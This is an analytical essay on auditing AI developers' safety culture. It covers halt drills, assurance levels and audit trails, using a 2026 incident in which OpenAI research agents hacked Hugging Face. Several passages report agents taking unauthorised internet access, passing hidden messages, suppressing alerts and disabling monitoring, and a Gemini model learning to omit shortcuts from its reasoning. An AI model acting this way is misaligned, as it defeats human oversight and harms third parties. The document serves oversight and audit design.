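The Nordic evaluation ran from February to November 2010, and the reactor stayed the same throughout. AI models change much faster. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began training several new research models in May and June, and one of them was mainly responsible for the breach in July. An evaluation over the same months as the Nordic one would have started before that training began and reported months after the breach. An assessor of an AI developer therefore needs records that the company keeps continuously, and short checks to repeat whenever a much stronger model appears.

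The hazard also exists before a company releases a model. OpenAI never intended to release the research model. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the European Union's duty to report serious incidents begins only when a company puts a model on the market, so it may not cover this model. An assessor who examined only released products would have missed the model.

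The science of predicting a model's behaviour is also incomplete. Engineers can use physical laws to calculate how a reactor will heat up if it loses its coolant, but nobody can calculate from a model's design what the model will do when given a task it cannot solve. OpenAI learned only afterwards, by reviewing old records, that the research model had increasingly tried to cheat as training went on.

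AI does much of a developer's own work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. An engineer who once spent ten minutes a day checking code would need seven and a half hours to check 45 times as much with the same care. Anthropic also estimated in September, based on ratings by its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

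### Questions and evidence

| Capacity | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Who may stop a training run or withdraw a model, and whose permission do they need? | The written rule, and records of the last ten stops |
| Control | How long does a stop take? | An unannounced drill, timed from the first alert until the last copy halts |
| Control | Who checks a change to training before it takes effect? | The review records for changes that the assessor picks at random |
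| Understanding | Do staff predict test results, and how often are they right? | Dated predictions that someone outside the team has kept |
| Understanding | Can staff explain the hazard analysis without reading from it? | Interviews with the people who approved it |
| Awareness | How long does a problem go unnoticed, and how long does the news take to reach someone who can act? | Dated alerts and messages |
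| Awareness | Do insiders or outsiders find the problems? | A list of recent problems, with who found each one |

The answers are most useful when compared over time. A company that took 40 days to pass on a warning in the spring and two days in the autumn has probably improved, regardless of its policy.

### How slowly a warning can travel

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 contains most of the dates an assessor would want. Here, an AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself using software tools.

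| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices that agents have unauthorised internet access and are leaving each other messages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, responders trace it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find a serious breach inside OpenAI's own systems and take the affected service offline |
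| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken into its systems |
| 19 July | A new alert leads responders to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own models with the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

The agents had begun leaving messages on 12 May, so it took about two weeks for anyone to notice. But on 5 July, some 40 days after that, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the messages or see why they mattered. The longer delay was therefore in passing the news on, which a better alarm alone would not have shortened. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July.

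Managers at the Moura coal mine received warnings and dismissed them, whereas the late-May observation at OpenAI apparently never reached the people who needed it. OpenAI's problem calls for a different remedy, such as a rule about what staff must report and to whom.

The decision of 27 June may have looked reasonable at the time because the models were taking a hacking test, and responders would have expected activity that looked like hacking. But a test likely to set off alarms also makes a real alarm easy to dismiss. An assessor should ask how responders are supposed to tell a real alarm from an expected one.

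Hindsight may also exaggerate the importance of the late-May observation. OpenAI's staff probably noticed many other oddities that spring which led to nothing. An assessor could pick 30 of these at random and find out how many reached someone with the power to stop a test. If 25 did, the company was unlucky with the late-May observation, but if only three did, it had no working channel for such news.

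OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that judge the delay differently. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", the wording Metz and Stone quoted in their Bloomberg story. The shorter account uses "should have" instead. By using "should", OpenAI admits that it fell short of a standard, not just that a better outcome was possible. An assessor would want to know what that standard was and whether it existed in May.

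The evidence on who finds problems is mixed. OpenAI's own staff noticed the internet access, and its own tools raised the alerts in June and July. But Hugging Face found the breach of its systems and announced it first. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, so it evidently did not suspect its own models. For each problem, an assessor should record separately who noticed the cause and who noticed the harm, because a developer may be good at spotting odd behaviour on its own computers but know little about what its models do elsewhere.

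### Stopping and restarting

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported that everything using that family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July they shut down one more version that they had since found. OpenAI could therefore truthfully give its stopping time as about five and a half hours, four days or ten days. If a single copy can do harm, the longest figure matters most, so the assessor should time a drill until the last copy halts and ask how the company knows it was the last.

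Whether five and a half hours is fast enough depends on how quickly harm can happen. Metz and Stone report that the agents did much of their work against Hugging Face within 13 hours. A company that needs almost half that time to begin stopping agents can limit the damage only if the alarm comes early, and in July it came six days after the break-in had ended.

OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule. Software monitors the models' actions and their written reasoning, the notes a model produces while it works on a problem. After the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But the company used this incident to improve how it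 searches for such behaviour, so the estimate may be too optimistic. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitor's designers had never seen.

Staff could also apply the rule less strictly over time. Suppose the monitor alerts them 20 times a week and 19 of the alerts are false. Pausing is expensive, and staff will soon learn that dismissing an alert is nearly always correct. An assessor can check for this by having someone else review a random sample of the dismissed alerts.

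Restarting deserves as much attention as stopping. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after it found a serious breach in its own systems, and the agents had internet access again the next day. Responders had repaired the faults they knew about. But Hollnagel asks what conditions must be met before normal work resumes, and a good answer would also have required an explanation of the models' behaviour. OpenAI now promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests that the old rules were not clear enough.

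OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it calls significant cost. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also delayed the release of its next model, Astra. These decisions are evidence that OpenAI can accept a loss for safety, but it made them while the press and state officials were watching. An assessor would learn more from the most recent run that the company stopped before any outsider knew of a problem.

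### Checking changes to training

A plant can lose control of a hazard through a badly reviewed modification. The equivalent at an AI developer is a change to how a model is trained, and Google disclosed an example in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

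Training had partly taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its notes, but a manager who saw only the first figure would have thought it was becoming more honest. Rasmussen and Svedung's warning that no control system performs better than its measuring channel is especially relevant here, because the error damaged the channel while improving the reading. OpenAI's 30-minute rule depends partly on software that reads such notes. A similar mistake there could make the alarm less sensitive, and staff might take the drop in alerts as good news.

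An assessor could test how a developer controls such changes by picking 20 at random from the past three months. For each one, she would ask who reviewed it before it took effect, what its author expected, and whether and how anyone checked what else the model had learned. If one change in ten had no review, her sample would include at least one unreviewed change about 88% of the time. She would also ask who noticed Google's error, how long after it began, and what would catch it now. If an engineer found it within a day through a routine check, that would be evidence that the company's controls work.

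The disclosure is also evidence of candour, though not very strong. Dragan and Popa use the error to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, so the admission supports an existing policy. OpenAI's admission about late May was more damaging to the company because it gave critics a date. But OpenAI had less choice about admitting its involvement, since Hugging Face had already announced the breach and found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. An assessor can judge candour better by comparing what a company has published with its internal list of problems, especially those that no outsider could have discovered.

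### Predicting results before seeing them

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing whether developers can predict how their systems will behave in new situations. Such a test measures understanding more directly than an interview, because a fluent explanation cannot make up for a wrong prediction. Staff should write down their predictions and give them to someone outside the team before the test begins, because people who know a result tend to remember having expected it.

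An assessor should ask how many of a model's bad results staff foresaw and how many false alarms they raised, because the total number of correct predictions can mislead. Suppose a model behaves safely in 45 of 50 tests. One team predicts "safe" every time and is right 45 times, but foresees none of the five failures. Another team foresees four of the five failures and raises five false alarms, so it is right only 44 times. The second team understands the model much better, despite its lower score.

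OpenAI could have made one important prediction from information it already had. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI later concluded that these 198 tasks contributed substantially to the incident, because the agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible. If staff had written down in June how they expected a persistent model to respond to a task it could not solve, some of them might have foreseen trouble, or they might at least have discovered that they disagreed.

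Wasil and colleagues also suggest a harder test, in which researchers must tell two models apart from their internal workings alone. The models are trained to behave identically in a set of situations, but one follows its developer's instructions, while the other follows them only when it infers that it is being watched. Guessing would get ten such pairs right only once in 1,024 attempts, so a perfect score would be good evidence that the researchers' tools work. It would be weaker evidence that the tools would work on a model that had become deceptive by accident, which might have different internal workings from one built for the test.

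### When AI drafts the hazard analysis

A company can seem to understand its hazards because an AI has described them well. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) examines what happens when an AI drafts a hazard analysis and an engineer then reviews it. The draft influences which hazards she considers relevant. She spends most of her time checking what it contains and little looking for what it lacks. If she thinks of a hazard that the AI left out, she doubts herself. Managers who have seen a draft appear within minutes also give her less time.

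Siddique treats each of these effects as a fraction and multiplies them. Suppose the engineer would find 85% of the hazards on her own, and the AI would find 65%. When she reviews the AI's draft, she can still think of 80% of the possible hazards, keeps 30% of her effort for independent search, retains 70% of the findings that the AI does not share, and has 60% of her usual time. Her chance of finding a hazard that the AI missed is then

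0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.086.

Together, the engineer and the AI find about 68% of the hazards (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 0.68). The engineer would have found more without the AI. If she did her own analysis first and then asked the AI what she had missed, they would find about 90% according to Siddique's model.

Siddique chose these fractions for illustration, and nobody has measured them in safety work. An engineer who is short of time will also cut back on independent search, so multiplying the fractions may count that loss twice. Siddique does cite some evidence for the general effect, from a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

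Current AI models may find far more than 65% of hazards. By Siddique's formula, once the AI alone finds about 84%, the list the engineer reviews is no longer worse than one she would write herself. (The paper prints 74%, which doesn't satisfy the formula.) If the AI finds 95%, the reviewed list will be much better than her own, but her review will add less than half a percentage point. The company will have an excellent list that nobody there could have written and perhaps nobody can explain. Even if the list is right, the company doesn't understand the hazards well enough, because staff will need their own knowledge when something happens that isn't on the list.

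An analysis that engineers have thought through can look the same as one they have merely approved. Siddique advises assessors to ask how people and AI divided the work, whether the AI was good enough for that arrangement, and where each claim came from. An assessor could also remove three important hazards from a copy of the analysis and ask the people who approved it what is missing. If they cannot say, the document is evidence of the AI's ability rather than theirs.

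### California's claim about culture

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the breach "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development before safety and accountability. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. No court has ruled on these allegations.

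OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company took the problem seriously and had made an extensive and transparent effort to address it, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

Bonta's claim about culture goes further than OpenAI's own accounts, which show that a warning did not reach the right people and that testing resumed before anyone in charge understood what had happened. A culture that ranks growth above safety would explain this, but so would an unclear reporting line or misplaced trust in the isolated environment. The best evidence would come from the discussions on 27 June and 7 July. If someone argued for a stop and a manager refused because of a release date, Bonta's claim would be much stronger. A lack of understanding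 is the more likely problem if nobody saw any conflict between safety and speed.

The state also says the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Dated predictions would be useful here too, because they would show what staff foresaw.

Bonta described the breach as one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure is worrying, but a developer that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than a less thorough one. An assessor would need to know how many tests OpenAI ran, how thoroughly it searched and what other developers found in equally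 thorough searches.

Pusateri's reply is somewhat persuasive, because Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during testing. If companies with different cultures have similar accidents, OpenAI's culture explains less of what happened. But sharing a weakness with other companies would not make OpenAI any safer, just as poor trust at two of BP's other refineries did not make Texas City any safer.

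### Whether industrial criteria suit a research laboratory

A developer that receives a poor rating could object that VTT's criteria come from nuclear plants, hospitals and railways, which mostly repeat known work within known limits and try to avoid surprises. A research laboratory exists to discover new things, so criteria that count surprises against it would fail it for doing its job.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that AI is so new that people must reinvent safety for it. They argue that the hazards behind famous disasters were often well known beforehand, but that organisations did not act on them. They see the same conditions throughout information technology, including constant rush, weak internal controls and cultures in which nobody wants bad news. OpenAI's case supports their argument, because a refinery could also lose track of a warning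 or restart too soon.

But Kroll and colleagues also decline to treat AI risk as a disaster in itself, because they think doing so distracts from how people and technology interact in real systems. The July breach makes that position harder to defend. Familiar organisational failures let it happen, but the models, unlike pipes and valves, took harmful actions that no human had directed. Lessons from older industries are therefore necessary but may not be sufficient, and each criterion needs its own test.

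| Criterion | Does it transfer? | What the assessor should change |
|---|---|---|
| People genuinely value safety | Yes | Look for decisions in which a safety check would have delayed a model |
| People understand safety as complex | Yes | Ask staff what safety depends on besides a model's test scores |
| People understand the hazards | Partly | Accept uncertainty, but expect staff to know which of their predictions are unreliable |
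| The organisation is mindful | Yes | Expect more than at a plant, because new hazards appear within months |
| People take responsibility for the whole | Yes | Ask what a researcher must do on seeing something odd in another team's test |
| The work is manageable | Partly | Compare the amount of AI-written work with the time people have to check it |
| The organisation sets limits and measures its margin | Partly | Limit what a model can reach and how long it runs, because nobody knows the limits of its abilities |

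The objection fails on most rows. Researchers can report an odd result promptly without knowing what it means, and the late-May observation would have been just as useful to OpenAI's leaders if the team had said it couldn't explain it. Mindfulness may even suit a laboratory better than a plant, since good researchers already look for evidence that they are wrong, though they may be less used to stopping when something surprises them.

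The objection is strongest for the criterion of understanding the hazards. If nobody can reliably predict what a new model will do, every developer will do badly on it, and an assessor who applied VTT's 2015 rule strictly might have to recommend that they all stop. Some people would accept that. An assessor who does not should not simply lower the standard, because a hazard is no smaller when nobody understands it.

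An assessor can require tighter limits where understanding is poor. A chemist who makes an unknown compound can't say whether it will explode, so she makes a few milligrams behind a blast screen. She has some control without much understanding, because the screen protects her whether or not her theory of the compound is right. A developer can similarly run a poorly understood model for a short time, without outside connections, while someone with the power to stop it watches. OpenAI's plan to surround risky work with several independent barriers follows the same principle.

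The chemist, however, can calculate the largest explosion that a few milligrams could cause and choose her screen accordingly. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment and considered it sound before its models got out. Models may also interfere with the instruments used to monitor them. According to the Associated Press, the lawsuit cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An assessor should therefore want at least one monitor that the models cannot reach, and ask outside experts to attack the barriers with the strongest models available. If the barriers fail and staff cannot predict what the model will do, the developer should not run it, even for research.

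## Writing a judgement that others can check

If an assessor's verdict forces a developer to stop using a model, the company, its investors, its regulator and its critics will all want to know how she reached it. None of them sat in on the interviews or watched the drills, so if she writes only that emergency arrangements are "weak", they can't check her judgement and can only decide whether to trust her.

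When a judgement sets out its steps, readers who disagree with it can point to the step they reject. They might think the criterion was too strict, for example, or that three drills were too few to support the conclusion.

### The parts of an audit trail

| What the assessor records | What can go wrong if she doesn't |
|---|---|
| The criteria, fixed and dated before she sees any evidence | She can choose a standard that fits an opinion she already holds |
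| A description of each rating level | Two assessors can mean different things by "good" |
| A log that links every finding to its source | Nobody can tell an observation from a rumour |
| Rules for conflicting evidence | She can side with whichever source she prefers |
| Any dissent within the team, with reasons | Readers mistake a narrow majority for a unanimous view |
| Her confidence in the verdict, with reasons | Readers trust a verdict based on three drills as much as one based on thirty |
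| What would change the verdict | The organisation doesn't know what to fix, and people rely on the verdict after it is out of date |

Outsiders also need to know that the date on the criteria is genuine. The assessor can deposit a copy with the regulator before she starts. If the document contains details that staff could exploit, such as the times of unannounced drills, she can publish a cryptographic hash of it instead. This is a short code calculated from the text, and it changes if anyone alters a word. When she releases the document, anyone can recalculate the code and check that it matches the published one.

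### Whether the criteria are good enough

A criterion fixed in advance can still be bad. Accountants have tests for criteria because they often vouch for things other than accounts, such as a company's sustainability report. The international standard for such work, IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), defines criteria as the benchmarks used to measure or evaluate whatever is being examined. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains five tests of whether criteria are suitable. The example below applies them to an AI developer's hypothetical claim that it can halt a hazardous training run within one hour.

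| Test | What it requires | What the assessor must settle for the one-hour claim |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The criterion helps readers of the report to make a decision | Whether a run could do serious harm in less than an hour |
| Completeness | It leaves out nothing that could affect the conclusion | Who would notice the danger, since a fast halt is useless if nobody does |
| Reliability | Similarly qualified assessors get reasonably consistent results | When the clock starts and stops |
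| Neutrality | It does not bias the conclusion | Who chooses the times of the drills |
| Understandability | Readers can follow the conclusion | Which runs count as hazardous |

The one-hour claim would most easily fail on reliability. OpenAI's stopping time in July could be hours or days, depending on which moment counts as the stop. If the assessor doesn't specify that moment, whoever writes the report can choose the answer.

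### How much assurance a verdict gives

The IAASB distinguishes two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the assessor does enough work to make the risk of accepting a false statement acceptably low, and then gives her opinion on the result. For limited assurance, she does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether she found anything that makes her believe the statement is materially wrong.

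In a reasonable-assurance report, an assessor might write, "In our opinion, the developer can halt a hazardous run within one hour." In a limited-assurance report, she would write, "Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that it cannot." A hurried reader will take both as a pass, but the assessor might reach the limited conclusion after only reading the policy and talking to the head of security. *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, guidance from Australia's auditing standards board (AUASB), says that in limited assurance she may follow up an odd figure by asking about it and considering the answer in light of what she already knows. She may also use quarterly data where a fuller examination would use monthly data, and a quarterly average of halting times could easily hide one halt that took far too long.

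Limited assurance is a reasonable way to check on a developer between full assessments, but a poor basis for letting it start a dangerous run. The report should state the level of assurance beside the verdict.

Who does the measuring also matters. In what the IAASB calls an attestation engagement, the assessor checks measurements made by someone else, often the company itself. In a direct engagement, the assessor takes the measurements. Direct measurement is much better for drills, because a company that runs its own drills knows when they are coming.

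Sometimes she cannot get enough evidence for either level. If a qualified conclusion would not be good enough for her readers, the standard requires her to withdraw or decline to give a conclusion. The NTSB did something similar when it declined to judge Boeing's safety culture. A rating scale therefore needs an entry for "could not determine", and a regulator should not treat that entry as a pass.

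### Describing the levels

Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), has worked with the industry to describe in detail what good and bad management look like. ORR's *The Risk Management Maturity Model* (2019), known as RM3, has 26 criteria, such as leadership, workload planning and incident investigation. It describes five levels for 25 of them. Assessors use the remaining criterion, culture, to collect what they learned about culture from the other 25.

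The middle column below shortens RM3's descriptions for emergency planning. The right-hand column is a constructed version for halting a training run.

| Level | RM3: emergency planning | Constructed: halting a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ad hoc | Nobody systematically identifies possible emergencies, and the organisation relies on the emergency services | No written rule states who may order a halt |
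| 2. Managed | Some plans exist for major emergencies, but each department makes its own | A rule exists, but a drill takes over an hour or more than one of the on-call staff cannot say who may order a halt |
| 3. Standardised | Training and resources are in place, and people understand their roles | Every drill ends within an hour, and no more than one of the on-call staff is unsure who may order a halt |
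| 4. Predictable | The organisation revises its procedures after exercises, and they demonstrably improve | As level 3, and later drills show that the company has fixed every delay found in earlier ones |
| 5. Excellence | The organisation looks for better methods elsewhere and shares its own | As level 4, and the company tests other developers' methods and publishes its own |

RM3's wording leaves the assessor a lot of discretion. Two people could easily disagree about whether staff "understand their roles", but they are less likely to disagree about how many of nine people answered a question correctly. The constructed version gains this precision by measuring less. It also assigns level 2 both to a company that failed every drill and to one that failed a single drill by a minute, so a report should always give the times as well as the level.

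ORR describes RM3 as a model for structuring discussions about evidence and next steps, and explicitly not as an audit or compliance tool. Anyone who adapts it to decide whether a company may operate needs stricter rules than ORR's. For example, ORR advises assessors to look for the most common level in the evidence for each criterion. This works for judging how an organisation usually operates but not how it handles emergencies, because an assessor could base the rating on two quick drills and disregard a third that took three hours.

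Two of ORR's other instructions suit both purposes. Assessors should consider whether their evidence is consistent, plentiful, good and recent, which gives them a sound basis for stating their confidence. They should also never combine the criteria into one overall level. A single figure can hide large differences. In one set of results in ORR's *Annual report of health and safety on Britain’s railways 2024 to 2025*, the written safety management system was at level 2, but individual assessments ranged from 1 to 4.

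If a report doesn't name the edition of RM3 it used, readers may think that a company has got worse when only the scale has changed. When ORR revised RM3 in 2019, it moved some kinds of evidence up or down a level and warned that organisations' ratings might change as a result.

### When small findings add up

An RM3 assessor starts with a criterion and looks for evidence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also works the other way, counting the findings its inspectors have already made and checking whether they form a pattern. It assigns findings to three areas that concern the organisation rather than a particular pump or valve. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (May 2026) gives the current thresholds.

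| Area | What counts as a "theme" at a site | When the NRC opens an "issue" |
|---|---|---|
| Human performance | 20 findings in 12 months | At the third assessment in a row with this theme |
| Finding and fixing problems | 12 findings in 12 months | At the third assessment in a row |
| Freedom to raise concerns | Within 18 months, one finding that affects more than one person, an NRC letter about staff being afraid to speak up, or serious enforcement action over discrimination | At the fourth assessment in a row, unless the NRC sees enough progress |

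Every six months, the NRC checks the previous 12 months for themes, so three checks in a row cover two years. A site would need at least 40 findings on human performance in that time before the NRC opened an issue, which is a formal statement of concern about the organisation. If the next assessment letter repeats it, the NRC may ask the company for an independent assessment of its safety culture.

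The threshold for freedom to raise concerns is rightly far lower. Frightened staff report fewer problems, so a high threshold would be hardest to meet at the sites where people are most afraid.

Until this year, inspectors had to choose among 23 narrower causes. NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) explains that this choice was partly subjective because several causes could fit the same finding. Inspectors and companies also spent more effort on the choice as a site approached a threshold, when a single label could decide whether the site crossed it. Three broad areas should produce more consistent labels, though partly just because there are fewer options. Two inspectors choosing at random would agree once in 23 times on the old list and once in three on the new one. But a company learns less from a broad label about what it should fix.

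It is harder to decide how high to set a threshold. After the NRC raised its thresholds in 2015, sites reached the threshold for a broad area 12 times and the threshold for a narrow cause six times, and the NRC opened only two issues. The earlier rule, which required four findings with the same cause, would have produced 89 themes, about half of them lasting for a single assessment. NRC staff concluded that companies were correcting themselves without further intervention, while some inspectors thought the thresholds were too high. The figures are compatible with both views. Themes do seem to be a warning sign, because the NRC also reports that plants with a theme were at least twice as likely as others to show declining performance within the next year.

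A count also depends on what inspectors decide to count. According to *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the NRC recently added numerical thresholds and standard questions for deciding whether a shortcoming is more than minor. This should make the decisions more consistent. But if the new screening excluded three of a site's 22 findings on human performance, the site's theme would disappear even though nothing at the plant had changed.

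### Claim, argument and evidence

A log of findings leaves out the reasons why those findings support a verdict. Safety cases often set out these reasons in a structure called claim, argument and evidence. The claim is a statement that is either true or false, and the evidence is what somebody observed. The argument is the reason for thinking the evidence supports the claim, including any assumptions.

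Suppose a developer claims that it can halt a hazardous run within an hour at any time, and a drill on a Tuesday morning ends after 22 minutes. To halt a run, somebody has to learn of the danger and order the halt, the software has to stop every copy, and somebody has to confirm that the last one has stopped. The argument might be that an unannounced drill tests all these steps together, so a quick drill is evidence that the whole process works.

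This argument assumes that the night shift would do as well as the Tuesday shift, and that the model won't interfere with the halt. Once the assessor writes these assumptions down, anyone can see that she needs a drill at night. An ordinary drill cannot test whether a model would resist being halted, so she must either limit the claim to models that don't resist or ask for a different test. She should ask for the test, because OpenAI has disclosed that its agents suppressed alerts.

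The structure can also make a weak argument look rigorous, because readers may not notice that one of the forty boxes in a neat diagram contains a guess.

### A constructed record

The following record is constructed, and no such developer exists. On 16 February, before any drill or interview, a team of three assessors fixed these terms:

- **Claim:** the developer can halt a hazardous training run within one hour.
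- **Scope:** any hour of any day on which such a run is under way, but not a model that resists.
- **Clock:** from the first alert until the last copy stops.
- **Required rating:** level 3 on the constructed scale above. Below that level, the developer may not start or continue a hazardous run.
- **Conflicts:** the slowest drill counts. If different kinds of evidence point to different levels, the lower level stands until a further test explains why.

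The team then collected its evidence.

| No. | Finding | Source | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A halt took 22 minutes | Computer logs, Tuesday 3 March, 10:15 | Full staff on duty |
| 2 | A halt took 35 minutes | Computer logs, Thursday 19 March, 16:40 | Full staff on duty |
| 3 | A halt took 3 hours, of which the engineer on duty spent 2 hours 40 minutes looking for someone to order it | Computer logs and phone records, Sunday 5 April, 02:10 | The only night drill |
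| 4 | 4 of 9 on-call staff could not say who may order a halt | Separate interviews, 7 to 9 April | Some had probably heard about the Sunday drill |
| 5 | Any on-call engineer may order a halt alone | Written policy of 12 January | Shows only what managers intended |

The developer is rated level 2 because it has a written rule, but one drill took over an hour and more than one person was unsure of the rule. The three drills took 79 minutes on average, with a median of 35 minutes, and a critic and the company would each quote the figure that suited them. Neither figure affects the rating, because the team decided in February that the slowest drill would count.

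Some evidence counts against the rating. In all three drills, the software stopped every copy within 20 minutes of the order, and the policy is sensible. The engineer on duty that Sunday already had the authority he needed, but he didn't know this and spent 2 hours 40 minutes looking for it. This evidence does not change the rating, but it changes the recommendation, because the company needs to tell people about the rule rather than buy better software.

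**Confidence.** The team is highly confident that the claim is false as stated, because one three-hour halt is enough to disprove it. It has little idea how often a halt would take too long, because with one failure in three drills, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 91%.

One assessor dissented and wanted level 1, because almost half the on-call staff didn't know the rule and so couldn't follow it during a night-time incident. The other two shared her worry but pointed out that level 1 requires the absence of a written rule. She had found a flaw in the level descriptions. The team agreed to correct it for the next assessment but not this one, because rewriting a level after seeing the evidence would defeat the purpose of setting the levels in advance.

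In their reply, managers pointed out that 5 April was Easter Sunday, when senior staff were hard to reach, and asked the team to exclude that drill. The team added the holiday to the log but kept the drill, because a hazardous run was under way that morning. Managers accepted the interview finding and promised that every future alert would remind the engineer that he may order a halt himself. The team printed the reply in full but did not raise its rating on the basis of the promise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of arrangement, which gives a company a structured chance to correct factual errors without undue influence on the conclusions.

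In April the team also wrote down what would raise the rating to level 3. The developer would have to complete ten unannounced drills, each within an hour and at least four of them at night or on a weekend, with no more than one on-call person unsure of the rule. Three drills would have been too few, because a company that fails one drill in five would pass three in a row about 51% of the time, but ten in a row only about 11% of the time.

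The ten drills took place between June and August, and the slowest lasted 47 minutes. Ten of the 11 people then on call knew the rule. On 1 September the team raised the rating to level 3. Its confidence was moderate because the developer had used harmless runs for these drills, and a hazardous one might be harder to stop. The April rating stays in the record. The new rating expires after six months, or sooner if the developer changes its training software or reorganises its on-call team. Brundage and colleagues similarly want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to expire automatically when those conditions change.

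### Protecting people and secrets

Anyone at this developer could look up who was on duty at 02:10 on Easter Sunday. If managers punish that person, colleagues will be more careful about what they tell the next assessor. Removing the date from the published report would keep the public from identifying the person, but managers still could. Before the first drill, the team should get the company's written agreement not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake during a drill.

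Interviewees are easier to protect. The log can identify each person by a code, and the assessors can keep the list of names elsewhere. They should also watch for counts that reveal individual answers, as "nine of nine" does and "four of nine" does not. If none of the nine on-call staff knew the rule, the assessors could write in the published report that "most" did not know it, and keep the exact number in the confidential record.

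To protect company secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the assessment team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public can get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, get the full version. Redaction makes a report harder to check, and a company may be tempted to call an embarrassing fact a secret. The report should therefore label each redaction with the kind of information removed and whether it affects a rating, such as "network address, no effect".

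Readers still need a reason to believe the labels. A second assessor who did not work on the first assessment and does not answer to the first team can provide one by picking entries at random and tracing each back to its source. She needs full access to the names, recordings and unredacted logs to do this. If six of 60 entries were wrong and she checked 20, she would have a 92% chance of finding at least one error. She could also phone a few interviewees to ask whether the notes of their interviews are fair.

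The second assessor then publishes how many entries she checked, how many were correct, and whether any redaction hides something that would lower a rating. None of this exposes a name or a secret. This check is weaker than letting everyone see the evidence, because the public has to trust two assessors rather than one, but the first assessor now runs a serious risk of being caught if they invent or omit a finding.

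### The danger of box-ticking

Critics of fixed criteria fear that assessors will stop thinking. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, warns that a safety audit can become a box-ticking exercise that wastes resources and creates a false sense of security. He also cites Michael Power, who studied financial auditing and called it a "ritual of verification" that mainly reassures people.

Britain's railways show that good level descriptions don't prevent this. In his *Chief Inspector's review* for 2025 to 2026, which draws on RM3 assessments, Richard Hines complains that assurance too often shows that arrangements exist on paper, with little evidence that they work in practice. An AI developer could likewise become excellent at halting training runs within an hour while neglecting anything that isn't timed.

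This is a good reason to choose criteria that a company cannot meet with paperwork. The developer in the constructed example had a good policy, and only the drill showed that the engineer on duty didn't know it. Assessors should also reserve some of their time, and a page of the report, for anything important that the criteria missed. At the flour mill, an assessor would have used that page to report the dust on the beams.

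Written rules can also allow for exceptions. The NRC normally decides how closely to supervise a plant by using a table that prescribes a response for the plant's results. If that response seems wrong, a regional office can ask to depart from it. The office must describe the plant's problems, what the table requires, what it wants to do instead and why. The NRC's most senior staff official must approve the request, and the NRC publishes it. A departure may change the response but not the plant's category, so an exception can't make the results look better than they are.

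### Holding an open judgement to account

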